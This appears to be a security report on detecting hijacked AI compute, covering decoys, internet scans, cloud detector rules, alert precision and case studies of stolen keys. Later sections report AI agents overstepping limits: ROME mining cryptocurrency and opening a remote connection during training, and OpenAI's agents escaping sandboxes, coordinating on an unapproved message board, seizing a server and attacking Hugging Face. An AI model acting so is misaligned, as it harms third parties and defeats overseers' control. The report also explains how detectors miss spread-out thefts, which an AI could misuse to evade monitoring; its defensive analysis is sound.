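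Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on its decoys. Some intruders sent their own AI work through exposed servers, including agents that attacked other organisations. Elzer and colleagues saw no attacks on third parties through Ollure. Differences in the decoys' capabilities could explain this, since an agent needs a working model to choose its next action.

A decoy can also work as a detector inside an operator's own network. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a model server that belongs to no project, or a key that no program needs, so almost any use of one deserves investigation. Harmless scanners also contact decoys on the public internet, but on a private network the main false alarms would come from the operator's own security scans and curious employees. Recall is limited because a decoy misses every intruder who never touches it, such as a thief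 who already has a working key.

### Counting exposed servers

Internet scans look for real servers instead of waiting for attackers. A scanner tries to connect to each public address on the port Ollama uses and checks whether the reply looks like Ollama's.

*Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day scan by SentinelLABS (the research group of the security company SentinelOne) and Censys (which catalogues machines on the internet). They found 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. They saw 36 per cent of these hosts only once. The 13 per cent they saw more than 100 times each accounted for nearly 76 per cent of all observations.

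Far fewer servers are open to thieves at any moment than the figure of 175,000 suggests. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports daily scans over a year from February 2025, with three days lost to failures. The scans found 152,137 addresses in total, but only 13,254 were reachable on an average day. About 770 addresses disappeared each day, and a similar number of new ones replaced them.

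Part of this difference arises because Xu and colleagues counted addresses, and a cloud machine may receive a new address when its owner restarts it. A machine that changed address every week would add 52 to the yearly total but only one to the count on any given day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, while 10.3 per cent appeared on at least 90. The daily figure is therefore a better guide to how many targets a thief has. It still leaves out servers on other ports or IPv6 addresses, which the researchers did not scan.

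Old software adds to the risk on these servers. Xu and colleagues checked whether the version of Ollama on each server included the fixes for five known security flaws. For each flaw, at most 2.9 per cent of the addresses that started with an unfixed version had upgraded by the end of the study. But an old version number does not prove that an intruder could exploit the flaw, since that also depends on how the owner has configured the server.

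#### Exposure and compromise

Neither scan measured whether strangers had used the servers, which would make them compromised or hijacked. An exposed server is only one that a stranger could use. Xu and colleagues requested just the list of models and the software version, and deliberately sent no prompts. A prompt would have shown whether a stranger could run a model on the server, but it would also have been a small unauthorised use of somebody else's machine.

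SentinelLABS measured how many hosts had a model running at the time of the scan. A running model could be processing requests from its owner or a thief, or it could be idle, since Ollama can keep a model in memory between requests. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would need the server's request log and a list of authorised users, which only the owner could supply.

The scans set an upper limit on one form of hijacking. If 13,254 addresses were reachable on an average day, at most that many could have been hijacked through an open Ollama server on the standard port at addresses the scan could see. The true number could be as low as zero.

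The decoys suggest that strangers contact most exposed servers, since even the quietest copy of Ollure received about 244 requests a day. The number of thefts can't be reliably estimated from these contacts. Some of the exposed servers found in the scans may be decoys, because a good imitation of Ollama would pass the scanners' test.

### What the cloud providers' detectors look for

A cloud provider can see its customers' real activity, at least on the services it hosts. In July 2026, AWS added AI Protection to GuardDuty, its threat-detection service. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, the feature reads account logs and records of calls to Bedrock and SageMaker AI, two services for running models. Each alert names the identity that called the model. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* explains that the feature compares calls with a baseline for that identity or the whole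 account. This applies Denning's method of user profiles to AI models.

Google's equivalent examines customers' logs as they arrive, and a related service monitors activity inside agents that customers run on Google's platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists malicious programs, container escapes and reverse shells (connections that give an outsider a command line) among the events the related service detects.

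The table describes some of the two companies' rules. The legitimate causes in the last column are invented examples.

| Rule | What sets it off | A legitimate cause |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: cost harvesting | The amount of text sent to or from a model is far from the baseline | A developer starts summarising long reports |
| AWS: Bedrock logging disabled | Somebody turns off the logs for Bedrock | An administrator wants to reduce storage costs |
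| Google Cloud: new AI method | An identity administers an AI service in a way that is new, or that it has not used for some time | An employee joins an AI project |
| Google Cloud: new geography | Somebody uses an AI service from an unfamiliar place | An employee travels |
| Google Cloud: dormant account | An account for programs becomes active in an AI service after a long silence | A yearly job runs |
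| Google Cloud: attack tools | An attack tool runs in an agent's environment | The company's security team tests the agent |

Microsoft's Defender for Cloud has similar alerts for AI services on Azure, including one for "wallet attacks", in which an attacker sends a model many requests to run up the owner's bill. GuardDuty also has older rules for machines that contact cryptocurrency-mining services.

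These rules cover stolen cloud credentials better than open servers. AWS's AI Protection reads records from AWS's own AI services, so it would miss a stranger's requests to an Ollama server a customer had installed on a rented machine. The customer would need a sensor on the machine, such as the one Wiz sells, to detect a break-in there.

AWS gives its cost-harvesting alert a low severity by default. That is reasonable if most unusual usage is legitimate, but a team that reviews only medium- and high-severity alerts would miss this one.

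AWS, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have published recall or false-positive rates for these rules. Customers can learn from the documentation what a rule looks for, but not how many alerts to expect or how many hijackings it will miss. The companies could at least measure precision by recording what customers found when they investigated a sample of alerts.

### False alarms in practice

Most of what researchers know about alerts in real security teams concerns ordinary computer systems. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security operations centre staff and interviewed 21. The participants confirmed that their tools produced many false positives and that they had to check alerts by hand. The 99% in the title is not a measured error rate, and the study is too small to provide one.

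Its more useful finding is that participants attributed most of their false positives to what the researchers call benign triggers, where the detector correctly identifies the activity it was designed to find, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that flags logins from new countries works as intended when an employee logs in while traveling abroad, even though there is no attack.

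If a detector misreads its data, its developer can correct the software, but recognising a benign trigger requires information about the organisation, such as who is travelling or which team has just started an AI project. Some products try to supply part of this context. AWS, for example, shows analysts a user's normal activity alongside the unusual activity, and groups past behaviour by how often it occurred.

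Benign activity on AI services probably triggers many alerts because companies are still adopting these services. Elastic's *Unusual GCP Event for a User*, a machine-learning rule for Google's cloud, lists the adoption of new services and changes in how people use existing ones among its causes of false positives. Classmethod's *GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* describes a trial of AI Protection in which sending several prompts to a model triggered an alert for anomalous use. The use was authorised, but it was also new, and the rule is meant to detect new use.

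A hypothetical company shows how quickly alerts about new activity could accumulate. If 500 people and programs administer its AI services, and each does something new four times a year, a rule that flags new activity would raise 2,000 alerts a year, or five or six a day. If the company suffers one hijacking a year and the rule detects it, only one alert in 2,000 would be correct, a precision of 0.05 per cent. One analyst could still handle the daily alerts if each took only a message to a colleague to check. But after several hundred harmless explanations, the analyst may accept the next one too readily.

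Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of alerts about AI workloads, so there are no field measurements to compare with the laboratory results. Such a study would need to record how many alerts each rule triggered, what share had a legitimate explanation and how long analysts took to find that explanation.

### Can any of this yield a base rate?

To calculate a base rate, an operator needs the number of hijacked units and the total number of units from the same population. None of the studies above supplies both. Decoys have no legitimate users, so almost everything they record is unwanted, and an operator can't use them to estimate what share of activity on a normal server is hijacked. Scans count servers that a thief could use, whether or not anyone has hijacked them. Wiz reports that 90 per cent of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software, which helps in estimating the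 total but not the number hijacked.

Cloud providers are in the best position to estimate how often accounts are hijacked. If a provider with 1,000,000 customer accounts with AI services confirms 500 hijackings in a year, at least 0.05 per cent of those accounts were hijacked. If its detectors and customers find half of all hijackings, the true rate is 0.1 per cent. If they find only one in twenty, it is 1 per cent. The provider can't work out which rate is right from the confirmed cases alone.

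Every count of thefts omits the undetected ones, which probably differ from those detected. A theft that multiplies a small company's bill is easy to notice. METR, which was not paying for its credits, did not notice a much larger loss at first. Confirmed cases therefore probably overrepresent large, sudden thefts from customers who watch their spending.

Security companies' data is also biased because they mainly see their own customers. Customers who pay for monitoring may protect their keys better than average, which would make the measured rate too low for the whole market. They may also have bought the product because they had already been attacked, which would make the rate too high. Security companies also sell protection against the threats they describe, so they have a reason to report a large number of "attacks" without explaining that most are greetings.

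A provider could estimate how many hijacked accounts it has missed by using a method from wildlife research. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many of a second catch already have marks. The provider could treat two detection methods as the two catches. Suppose that spending alerts find 20 hijacked accounts, and a separate review of login records finds 10, including 4 that the alerts also found. This suggests that the alerts catch about 40 per cent of all hijackings. The estimated total is therefore 20 / 0.4, or 50, of which the two methods together found 26.

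The estimate assumes that an account on one list is no more likely than any other hijacked account to be on the other. But a careless thief might both run up a large bill and log in from a strange place. The lists would then overlap too much, and the provider would underestimate the total. With only four accounts in common, chance could also change the estimate considerably. Inspecting accounts at random would avoid the underestimate caused by overlap, but if 0.1 per cent of accounts were hijacked, the provider would have to inspect 10,000, with their owners' help, to find about ten hijackings.

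## Case reports of stolen keys, cloud accounts and servers

Reports on individual thefts can't supply a base rate either, but they show what intruders did, in what order, and which records they left behind. Most come from security companies that investigated the incidents. The reports usually describe how the intruder got in and often give a cost, but they less often identify who noticed the theft or how long it took to notice.

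### The first cases, 2024 and 2025

The case that gave LLMjacking its name began with a flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024), intruders used the flaw to break into a system, copied Amazon cloud credentials from it, and tried to reach Anthropic's Claude models through the victim's account. Sysdig researchers found that the intruders had a script for testing stolen keys from many providers. During the tests, the intruders ran no real prompts and checked only what each credential could do and how large its quota was.

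These checks are too small to trigger a spending alert, but they can still appear in the account's log. The intruders also looked up the account's logging settings, probably to learn whether the owner would see their prompts. A program that only calls a model doesn't need to do this, so the lookup is a useful early sign of an intrusion, although compliance software does it routinely.

Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Alessandro Brucato of Sysdig added that a thief who uses up the whole quota also locks the owner out. A company may therefore learn of a theft when its own programs fail, before it sees the charges.

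The evidence for resale was still indirect. The script worked with a reverse proxy, a server that passes on customers' requests without showing them the key. Brucato thought the intruders were probably planning to sell access this way.

Within months, intruders were switching on models themselves instead of using only those the owner had enabled, according to a Sysdig follow-up described in Security Solutions Media's *The Rise of LLMjacking*. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 model requests in July 2024. In February 2025 it reported that resale proxies had added DeepSeek models within days of their release, using stolen DeepSeek keys. Sysdig has since described an underground market that sells unauthorised access at scale. An alert rule that lists particular models or providers will therefore go out of date quickly.

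### Half a million calls in eight hours

The most expensive published thefts are more recent. Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) covers incidents at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. In one, a thief made more than 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, according to Help Net Security.

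That is at least 17 calls a second, each costing a little under $2. At that price, the calls must have been long and made to expensive models, unlike the greetings and arithmetic questions that decoys mostly record. If the thief spent at a steady rate, the victim lost about $35 a second. The victim would have lost about $31,000 before an alert at 15 minutes, and might have lost the whole amount before a daily budget check.

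In other incidents, charges passed $100,000 in a single day. Some organisations lost $1 million in total before they revoked the thief's access, according to Google, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. TechRadar reports six-digit costs in six minutes, but that rate would be at least eight times that of the theft of nearly $1 million.

#### Who buys the access

The thief in the eight-hour case was supplying Jet Night, one of the services that pool and resell stolen access. Jet Night charges about $60 a month for an unlimited plan, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's analysts conclude that the service can profit only by using stolen keys.

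The low price alone does not prove theft. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes sellers of cheap premium access who obtain it by registering accounts automatically and abusing free trials. The keys that the group's analysts traced to Jet Night are better evidence, as are the outages that the service announced to its customers, which probably occurred when victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys.

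Another resale service, newapi.pro, received a company's AI access through a domain that an attacker had registered to resemble one of the company's internal machines. Someone skimming the network records might have mistaken the domain for a real internal machine, but a rule that allows only an exact list of destinations would have flagged it.

The market seems to be growing. SecurityBrief US reports that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* quotes Jamie Collier of Google as saying that his team saw only a few incidents at the start of the year and now sees a whole ecosystem. Some of that growth may come from investigators looking harder. Supply can also increase quickly. SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker whose agents ran inside a victim's cloud compromised thousands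 of credentials in under six hours.

Reselling a stolen key changes the traffic an operator sees. A company's own program tends to send similar requests to one or two models, whereas a resold key carries requests from many strangers, who want different models, write prompts of different lengths and work at different hours. Techzine describes a service, silver.inc, that offered models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 per cent off.

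#### What the intruders changed, and what Google advises

Several of the thieves left administrative records as well as high bills. A group that Google calls UNC6993 gained access through a misconfigured service account key (a credential for a program). It then tried to create more API keys, enabled AI services in the victim's projects, and soon ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another intruder signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements for premium models and kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around usage limits. This makes per-account limits less effective, but it also fills the administration log with new identities. Build systems can produce a similar pattern, so an operator would need to know which of their build systems do this.

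Google advises companies to treat anyone enabling an AI service without authorisation as a critical security event, and to give each identity only the permissions it needs. Unauthorised cases are hard to identify because the log records that somebody enabled a service, but not whether the company had approved it.

Budget alerts are a useful backstop, but they depend on billing data that may be hours old. At $35 a second, a thief passes a $500 limit in about 15 seconds, but if the billing data are an hour behind, the loss by the time of the alert is about $125,000. A limit on requests or tokens acts much sooner because the provider or the company's gateway applies it as each call arrives.

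### CrowdStrike's two-minute burst

Such a limit slowed down a theft that CrowdStrike investigated in May 2026. Business Standard gives the order of events:

1. The intruder used a long-lived key to enter a cloud account and checked what the account was allowed to do.
2. The intruder tried to reach the hosted models, and the cloud service refused.
3. The intruder obtained temporary credentials with greater permissions.
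4. In the administrative console, the intruder completed the steps that the provider requires before it grants access to models.
5. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, until the service throttled them.

The burst averaged about 1,700 requests a second, nearly a hundred times the rate in the Jet Night case. The requests varied in size and went to several models in several regions. CrowdStrike concluded that many came from customers whose traffic the intruder was routing through the account. The intruder also sent small requests to check that the service was still working.

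Throttling helps at this speed because it works without anyone recognising the theft, and no analyst could have investigated an alert within two minutes. The earlier steps offered a better chance of detection, because the logs show a denied request followed by a rise in permissions before the expensive calls begin. Employees are also denied access and later granted it, but usually by a colleague. An identity that raises its own permissions and then calls the model it was denied is worth investigating even if it has incurred no charges.

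### An AI platform inside a victim's cloud

In the April 2026 case that began with a leaked access token, the intruder built something closer to a private AI department. ITmedia's Japanese article *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* lists the steps Mandiant found. The table pairs these steps with the records they would normally leave in a cloud account. The innocent explanations in the table are invented.

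| What the intruder did | Record to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Entered Google Cloud with a developer's exposed GitHub token | Use of the token from an unfamiliar place | The developer has a new laptop |
| Enabled Gemini Enterprise and started high-performance machines | New service; new machines | An AI project begins |
| Stored container images of LiteLLM and the agent software Manus | New image repository | A team is testing agents |
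| Put them on the public internet and changed the firewall | Public deployment; firewall change | A demonstration for customers |
| Created a service account with editing rights and exported its key | New identity; new key | An engineer automates a task |
| Searched the company's databases for stored keys and passwords | Unusual database queries | A security audit |
| Opened a notebook (an interactive programming environment) and ran an AI system on the company's data | New notebook machine; large reads of data | A researcher explores the data |
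| Asked for more GPUs and started several machines with 48 virtual processors | Quota request; new machines | A team prepares to train a model |

The activity in every row has an ordinary explanation, and a company starting an AI project might produce most of it within a week. The combination is more suspicious. A new project rarely needs to search the databases for passwords, and a careful engineer would not export a powerful key while opening the firewall. To notice the combination, an operator has to connect events from several services, which the provider may store in separate logs and a customer may read in separate tools.

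Much of the expense in this case was probably for rented machines, which token counts don't cover and which appear on a different line of the bill from model calls. An operator who watched only the hosted models would have seen the service being enabled but missed most of the other activity.

### Open servers and clusters

Intruders who directly take over a server leave most of their traces on that server. Microsoft (2026) investigated compromises of LiteLLM, RAGFlow (which lets a model answer questions from a company's documents) and Kestra (which runs scheduled workflows).

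On Kestra, the intruder ran shell commands from a workflow, explored the container environment, installed the mining program XMRig and collected data. Microsoft thinks the intruder probably got in by exploiting an exposed server. The case supports the earlier proposal to record the programs that a server starts, with evidence from a real intrusion instead of a decoy. But Kestra normally runs scripts, so a rule against all shells would raise constant false alarms. A known mining program would be a much clearer sign of intrusion.

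In the RAGFlow intrusion, the intruder wanted to intercept credentials for model providers as somebody entered them. An owner who noticed strange charges and replaced the key would have handed over the new one too, so the owner has to remove the intruder from the server before changing the keys.

Ray, a program that spreads AI jobs over many machines, accepts jobs from anyone who can reach its control interface. Its developers expect owners to keep that interface on a private network. *ShadowRay* (2024), a report by the security company Oligo, describes intruders who found Ray clusters open to the internet and submitted their own jobs. They mined cryptocurrency and copied passwords and keys, including keys for hosted models. Oligo dated the first attacks to September 2023, almost seven months before the report. A second report, in November 2025, describes a campaign in which hijacked clusters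 attacked other clusters and the mining software ran below full capacity, which made the extra load less obvious.

Intruders submit jobs to Ray through the same interface as legitimate users, so their jobs may look like any others in Ray's job log. GPU counters or records of connections to mining services could reveal the miners, but not an intruder who served a model on a cluster that already served models.

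In June 2026, Sysdig reported that someone was using an exposed Ollama server to power an automated attack tool. IT Brew reported that the tool was still being tested and that Sysdig saw no attack on anyone else.

### From the first check to mass use

The cases are similar enough to suggest a typical order of events. Red Canary's *Cloud service hijacking* describes the main steps in Amazon's cloud: an intruder lists the available models, requests access if necessary, and then calls them. The table adds the steps from the other cases.

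| Order | Event | Record | Where investigators saw it |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody tests a credential and checks its permissions or quota | Account and API logs | Sysdig's first case; CrowdStrike's case |
| 2 | The same identity lists models or looks up the logging settings | Account log | Sysdig's first case; Red Canary's general account |
| 3 | The service refuses a request for a model | API log | CrowdStrike's case |
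| 4 | New keys or service accounts appear, or an identity gains permissions | Identity log | CrowdStrike's case; UNC6993; the April platform |
| 5 | Somebody enables an AI service or asks for more quota | Administration log | UNC6993; the April platform |
| 6 | Small test calls succeed | API log | Thieves who tested keys from public code |
| 7 | Calls multiply, often across several models | API log | CrowdStrike's case; Jet Night |
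| 8 | Charges jump, or the owner's own programs hit their limits | Bill; error logs | Google's cases; Sysdig's warning |

No single published case contains all eight steps. A thief with a working key can go straight from the first step to the sixth if the service is already enabled. Nearly all the spending on model calls comes in the last two steps, so an operator who notices the theft earlier can stop it before it costs much. But the early steps are also the most ambiguous, because developers list models and request permissions every day.

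### A worked alert rule

One way to deal with this ambiguity is to wait for several of the events to occur together. The following rule is an invented example, with thresholds that an operator would have to adjust. It raises an alert when all three conditions are true of one cloud project within seven days:

- **New identity:** a person, program or key calls a hosted model for the first time in 90 days.
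- **New service:** somebody enables an AI service, or access to a model that the project has not used before.
- **Rise in tokens:** the project uses more than ten times its previous highest ten-minute total from the past 30 days, and at least 5 million tokens in ten minutes.

A newly enabled service has no past usage, and ten times zero is zero, so without the minimum of 5 million tokens, the first test prompt would count as a rise. Jet Night's supplier averaged more than 10,000 calls every ten minutes, and would have passed the minimum at just 500 tokens per call.

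Suppose a project normally uses at most 200,000 tokens in ten minutes. At 2.10 a.m. on a Sunday, an intruder creates a service account with a harmless name. (In one of Google's cases, the name suggested an internal tool for reducing bills.) At 2.14 the intruder uses the account to enable a new model, and at 2.20 to send a few short prompts. At 2.31 the account's usage jumps to 3 million tokens a minute.

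If the rule adds up tokens continuously, it fires before 2:33 a.m. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the theft has cost about $50 when the rule fires. If nobody acts until staff arrive at 9 a.m., the cost reaches about $11,700. A rule that ran once an hour could let through as much as $1,800 of usage before its first alert.

#### What else would set it off

Many legitimate events involve new identities, new services and more tokens all at once:

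- A company launches a product that uses a model.
- A provider retires a model, and a team moves to its replacement with new credentials.
- Engineers move an existing application to a new cloud project.
- A team compares several models before choosing one.
- Staff take part in a training course or a programming contest.
- Testers send heavy traffic to a service before it opens.
- A researcher runs a large batch of documents through a new model.

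Suppose a company has 300 cloud projects. Over a year, identities make 1,500 first calls to a model, and projects enable a service or model 120 times. In 60 of those cases, a legitimate rise in tokens follows within the week. If the company also suffers one theft and the rule detects it, the rule raises 61 alerts, of which one is correct, a precision of 1.6 per cent. This low precision is manageable because the rule raises just over one alert a week, and an analyst can clear most of them with a message to the project's owner. An alert on every new identity would produce about 29 a week.

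Combining the three conditions removes fewer false alarms than it might appear to, because a launch causes all three. A fourth condition should therefore be something that a launch does not usually cause. CrowdStrike's case suggests two candidates: an identity that raised its own permissions after a refusal, and calls spread over several models and regions. If the theft and only 6 of the 60 legitimate cases met at least one of these, one alert in seven would be correct. The false alarms would still include teams comparing models.

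The rule should not shut a project down automatically, since a false alarm on launch day would take the new product offline. The operator could instead cap the project's token rate at a modest level until its owner confirms the increase, and let teams register a launch beforehand to exempt it. The registration should specify the models, the identities and a maximum volume, to limit what an intruder could do under the exemption.

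#### Thefts that the rule would miss

If the thief who charged $82,000 to the three Mexican developers used their existing key on a service they already had, the rule would not have raised an alert, because token use would have risen hugely but no new identity or service would have appeared. A fixed ceiling would have worked well for the developers, but METR's staff would have needed a much higher one. The rule would also miss most of the activity in the April case unless the operator added a similar condition for machines and GPU hours.

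Open Ollama and Ray servers are outside its scope altogether, since they may have no cloud identities or token counts to examine.

### Small amounts from many accounts

Alerts that depend on a sudden rise in use become weaker if a thief spreads the same use over many accounts. Suppose a resale service needs $50,000 worth of model calls a day. Taking them all from one victim would trip almost any reasonable limit, but spreading them evenly over 1,000 victims adds only $50 a day to each account. If every victim has set an alert for a rise of $500 a day, spreading the theft this way cuts recall from 100 per cent to zero. Lowering the limit to $40 would restore recall, but might also flag legitimate use every busy afternoon.

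Over a month, $50 a day becomes $1,500, so a monthly comparison helps a victim whose bill normally varies by much less than that.

A model provider can compare accounts, so it can see patterns that no single customer could. If 1,000 unrelated customers' accounts all begin to receive requests from the same few addresses, or the same unusual test prompt, that overlap is evidence of theft. Addresses alone may not reveal the link, because resale services try to conceal where requests come from. The comparison also produces false positives, because many companies legitimately send their requests through the same software vendor or gateway. The provider would have to learn which intermediaries its customers use and ask them about any others.

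### Why published cases are mostly loud

The public is more likely to hear about a theft that runs up a million-dollar bill than one that runs up a $40 bill, because size matters at every stage before publication. The victim must notice the theft and then think it serious enough to call in a company like Mandiant, whose help would cost more than many small thefts. Investigators then choose which cases to describe, and journalists choose which of those to repeat.

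The first filter, whether victims notice a theft, can by itself strongly skew the known cases. In an invented example of 1,000 thefts, 100 are loud and 900 are quiet, and victims notice 90 per cent of the loud ones and 5 per cent of the quiet ones. They therefore notice 90 loud thefts and 45 quiet ones, so two-thirds of the known cases are loud, compared with a tenth of all thefts.

Quiet thefts also last longer. If 100 loud thefts last one day each and 900 quiet ones last 100 days each, the loud thefts account for 100 days of activity and the quiet ones for 90,000. An operator who inspected accounts on a random day would find that almost all the thefts in progress were quiet. The base rate of hijacked accounts on a given day therefore depends on how long thefts last as well as how often they begin.

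Spies have more reason than resellers to avoid detection. Ticong notes that the China-linked group Google suspects of running models in victims' clouds had earlier kept its access to some networks for more than a year. For resellers, light use would keep a stolen key working longer, but the owner may cancel it at any time, so it can make sense to use it up quickly.

Stopping loud thefts should still come first if the aim is to save money. Suppose each loud theft in the same invented population costs $100,000 and each quiet one costs $20 a day. The loud thefts then cost $10 million in total and the quiet ones $1.8 million. A company that can afford only one defence should probably choose a hard limit on usage.

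The bias is more harmful when researchers test a detector on published cases. If a new detector also catches 90 per cent of loud thefts and 5 per cent of quiet ones, it would find about 83 of the 135 known cases, a recall of 62 per cent. Its recall on all 1,000 thefts would be 13.5 per cent.

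## Case reports of agents that misused the compute they were given

An agent that misuses its owner's machines doesn't have to steal access first, as a thief would, because the owner already runs it there with valid credentials. The login records therefore look normal, and the misuse has to be detected some other way. Only a few such cases are public, all from companies that were training or testing their own models.

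### ROME and the firewall

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba described one case in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper about the agent ROME. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and restricts each one's network access.

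Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside break-in, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The team also found in the model's logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. The agent had used training GPUs for mining and had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. According to the team, the agent had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

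Matching the times of alerts and tool calls is good evidence only if each alert is compared with the agents on the server that sent the traffic. With thousands of sandboxes running, some agent is calling a tool at almost every moment, so an alert would almost always coincide with a tool call somewhere. If the agents on one server run code 10 per cent of the time, five unrelated bursts of traffic would all fall within that time by chance only once in 100,000 cases. The team refers to specific episodes, which suggests it made this kind of match, but it does not report how many alerts or episodes there were. It also gives no dates, so nobody can calculate how long the agent had been mining before the first alert, or how long the team took to find the cause.

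The team does not mention noticing missing GPU time, perhaps because GPU use was already uneven. Some GPUs sat partly idle while the slowest agents finished their tasks, and the software moved others between running agents and updating the model. The laboratory classifiers described earlier might have recognised mining in these conditions, but nobody has tested them on this kind of training.

### Press additions and a rival explanation

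Several press accounts make claims that the paper's section on the episode does not support. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers tightened restrictions on the model, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that ROME "was stopped". The section mentions neither. It says the team responded by collecting examples of safe and unsafe behaviour for later training. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says the behaviour did not appear during training. The behaviour did appear during training, but the firewall flagged it before the team saw anything in its training measurements.

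Press reports also attributed motives to ROME. Live Science presents the mining as a way to earn a higher score, while Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, suggests that ROME had worked out that more computing power and money would help it finish its tasks. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning and quotes nothing from the model's logs to support either motive.

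In a reply to *sfv's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, a reader doubts that the agent was responsible and suggests that ROME may have installed a malicious software package. A remote-access connection would be almost useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an outsider who wanted to explore the machine. If that is what happened, the ROME incident belongs with the thefts by outsiders.

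The published evidence fits both explanations, because the traffic would still coincide with the agent's tool calls if the agent had installed a package that contained an attacker's program. To decide between them, an investigator would need the exact commands, a record of which process started which, or the account that received the mined currency. The firewall alert was useful either way, but the remedy would be to retrain the model if the agent started the mining itself, and to block the package if the attacker's program did.

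### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents looked for the answers online instead. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on sandboxes to keep the models off the internet.

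OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' actions for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, and 700 took part in the attack.

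#### Warnings before the break-in

The messages began in mid-May on an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages, as well as internet access that the rules did not allow.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many connections to see which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

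Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package server, and another alert followed the next day. This time the responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that the agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

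The 27 June decision is the most instructive. The detector was right to raise an alert, and the responders correctly identified the source as a hacking test. Because people expect such a test to produce hacking, the alert may have seemed harmless. But the test only partly justified the probing, and the responders also needed to ask whether the targets were approved.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

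#### Why attribution took a week

The agents regained internet access on 8 July and began compromising Hugging Face's systems on Saturday, 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and that a combination of alerts revealed the break-in. The disclosure, published on Thursday, 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

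A passage from Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, recovered from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The agent averaged one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days, much faster than one person could sustain. This pace suggested automation but did not identify the operator. The agents had worked through public web services and other people's accounts, and on 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model they used.

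OpenAI had the opposite problem. It knew that its agents had taken over an internal server, but no alert had told its staff that they had entered Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of a talk by OpenAI, puts this on 16 July.)

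On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from accounts linked to the package server. The agents' activity that day played no part in the Hugging Face attack, and at first nobody connected the two. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials cancelled, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

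The two companies therefore did not identify the source of the attack until a week after it ended, when they compared specific credentials, accounts and machine names. They might have done so sooner if OpenAI's inquiry on 17 July had included a list of its research servers' names. Hugging Face could then have found a match, provided that it had already found the package server's name, but OpenAI's report does not give the date of that discovery. The identification also depended partly on luck, because the alert that started OpenAI's investigation concerned separate activity.

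Nobody outside the two companies has published a review of how OpenAI handled that week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, but the investigators' report gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

### How long discovery took

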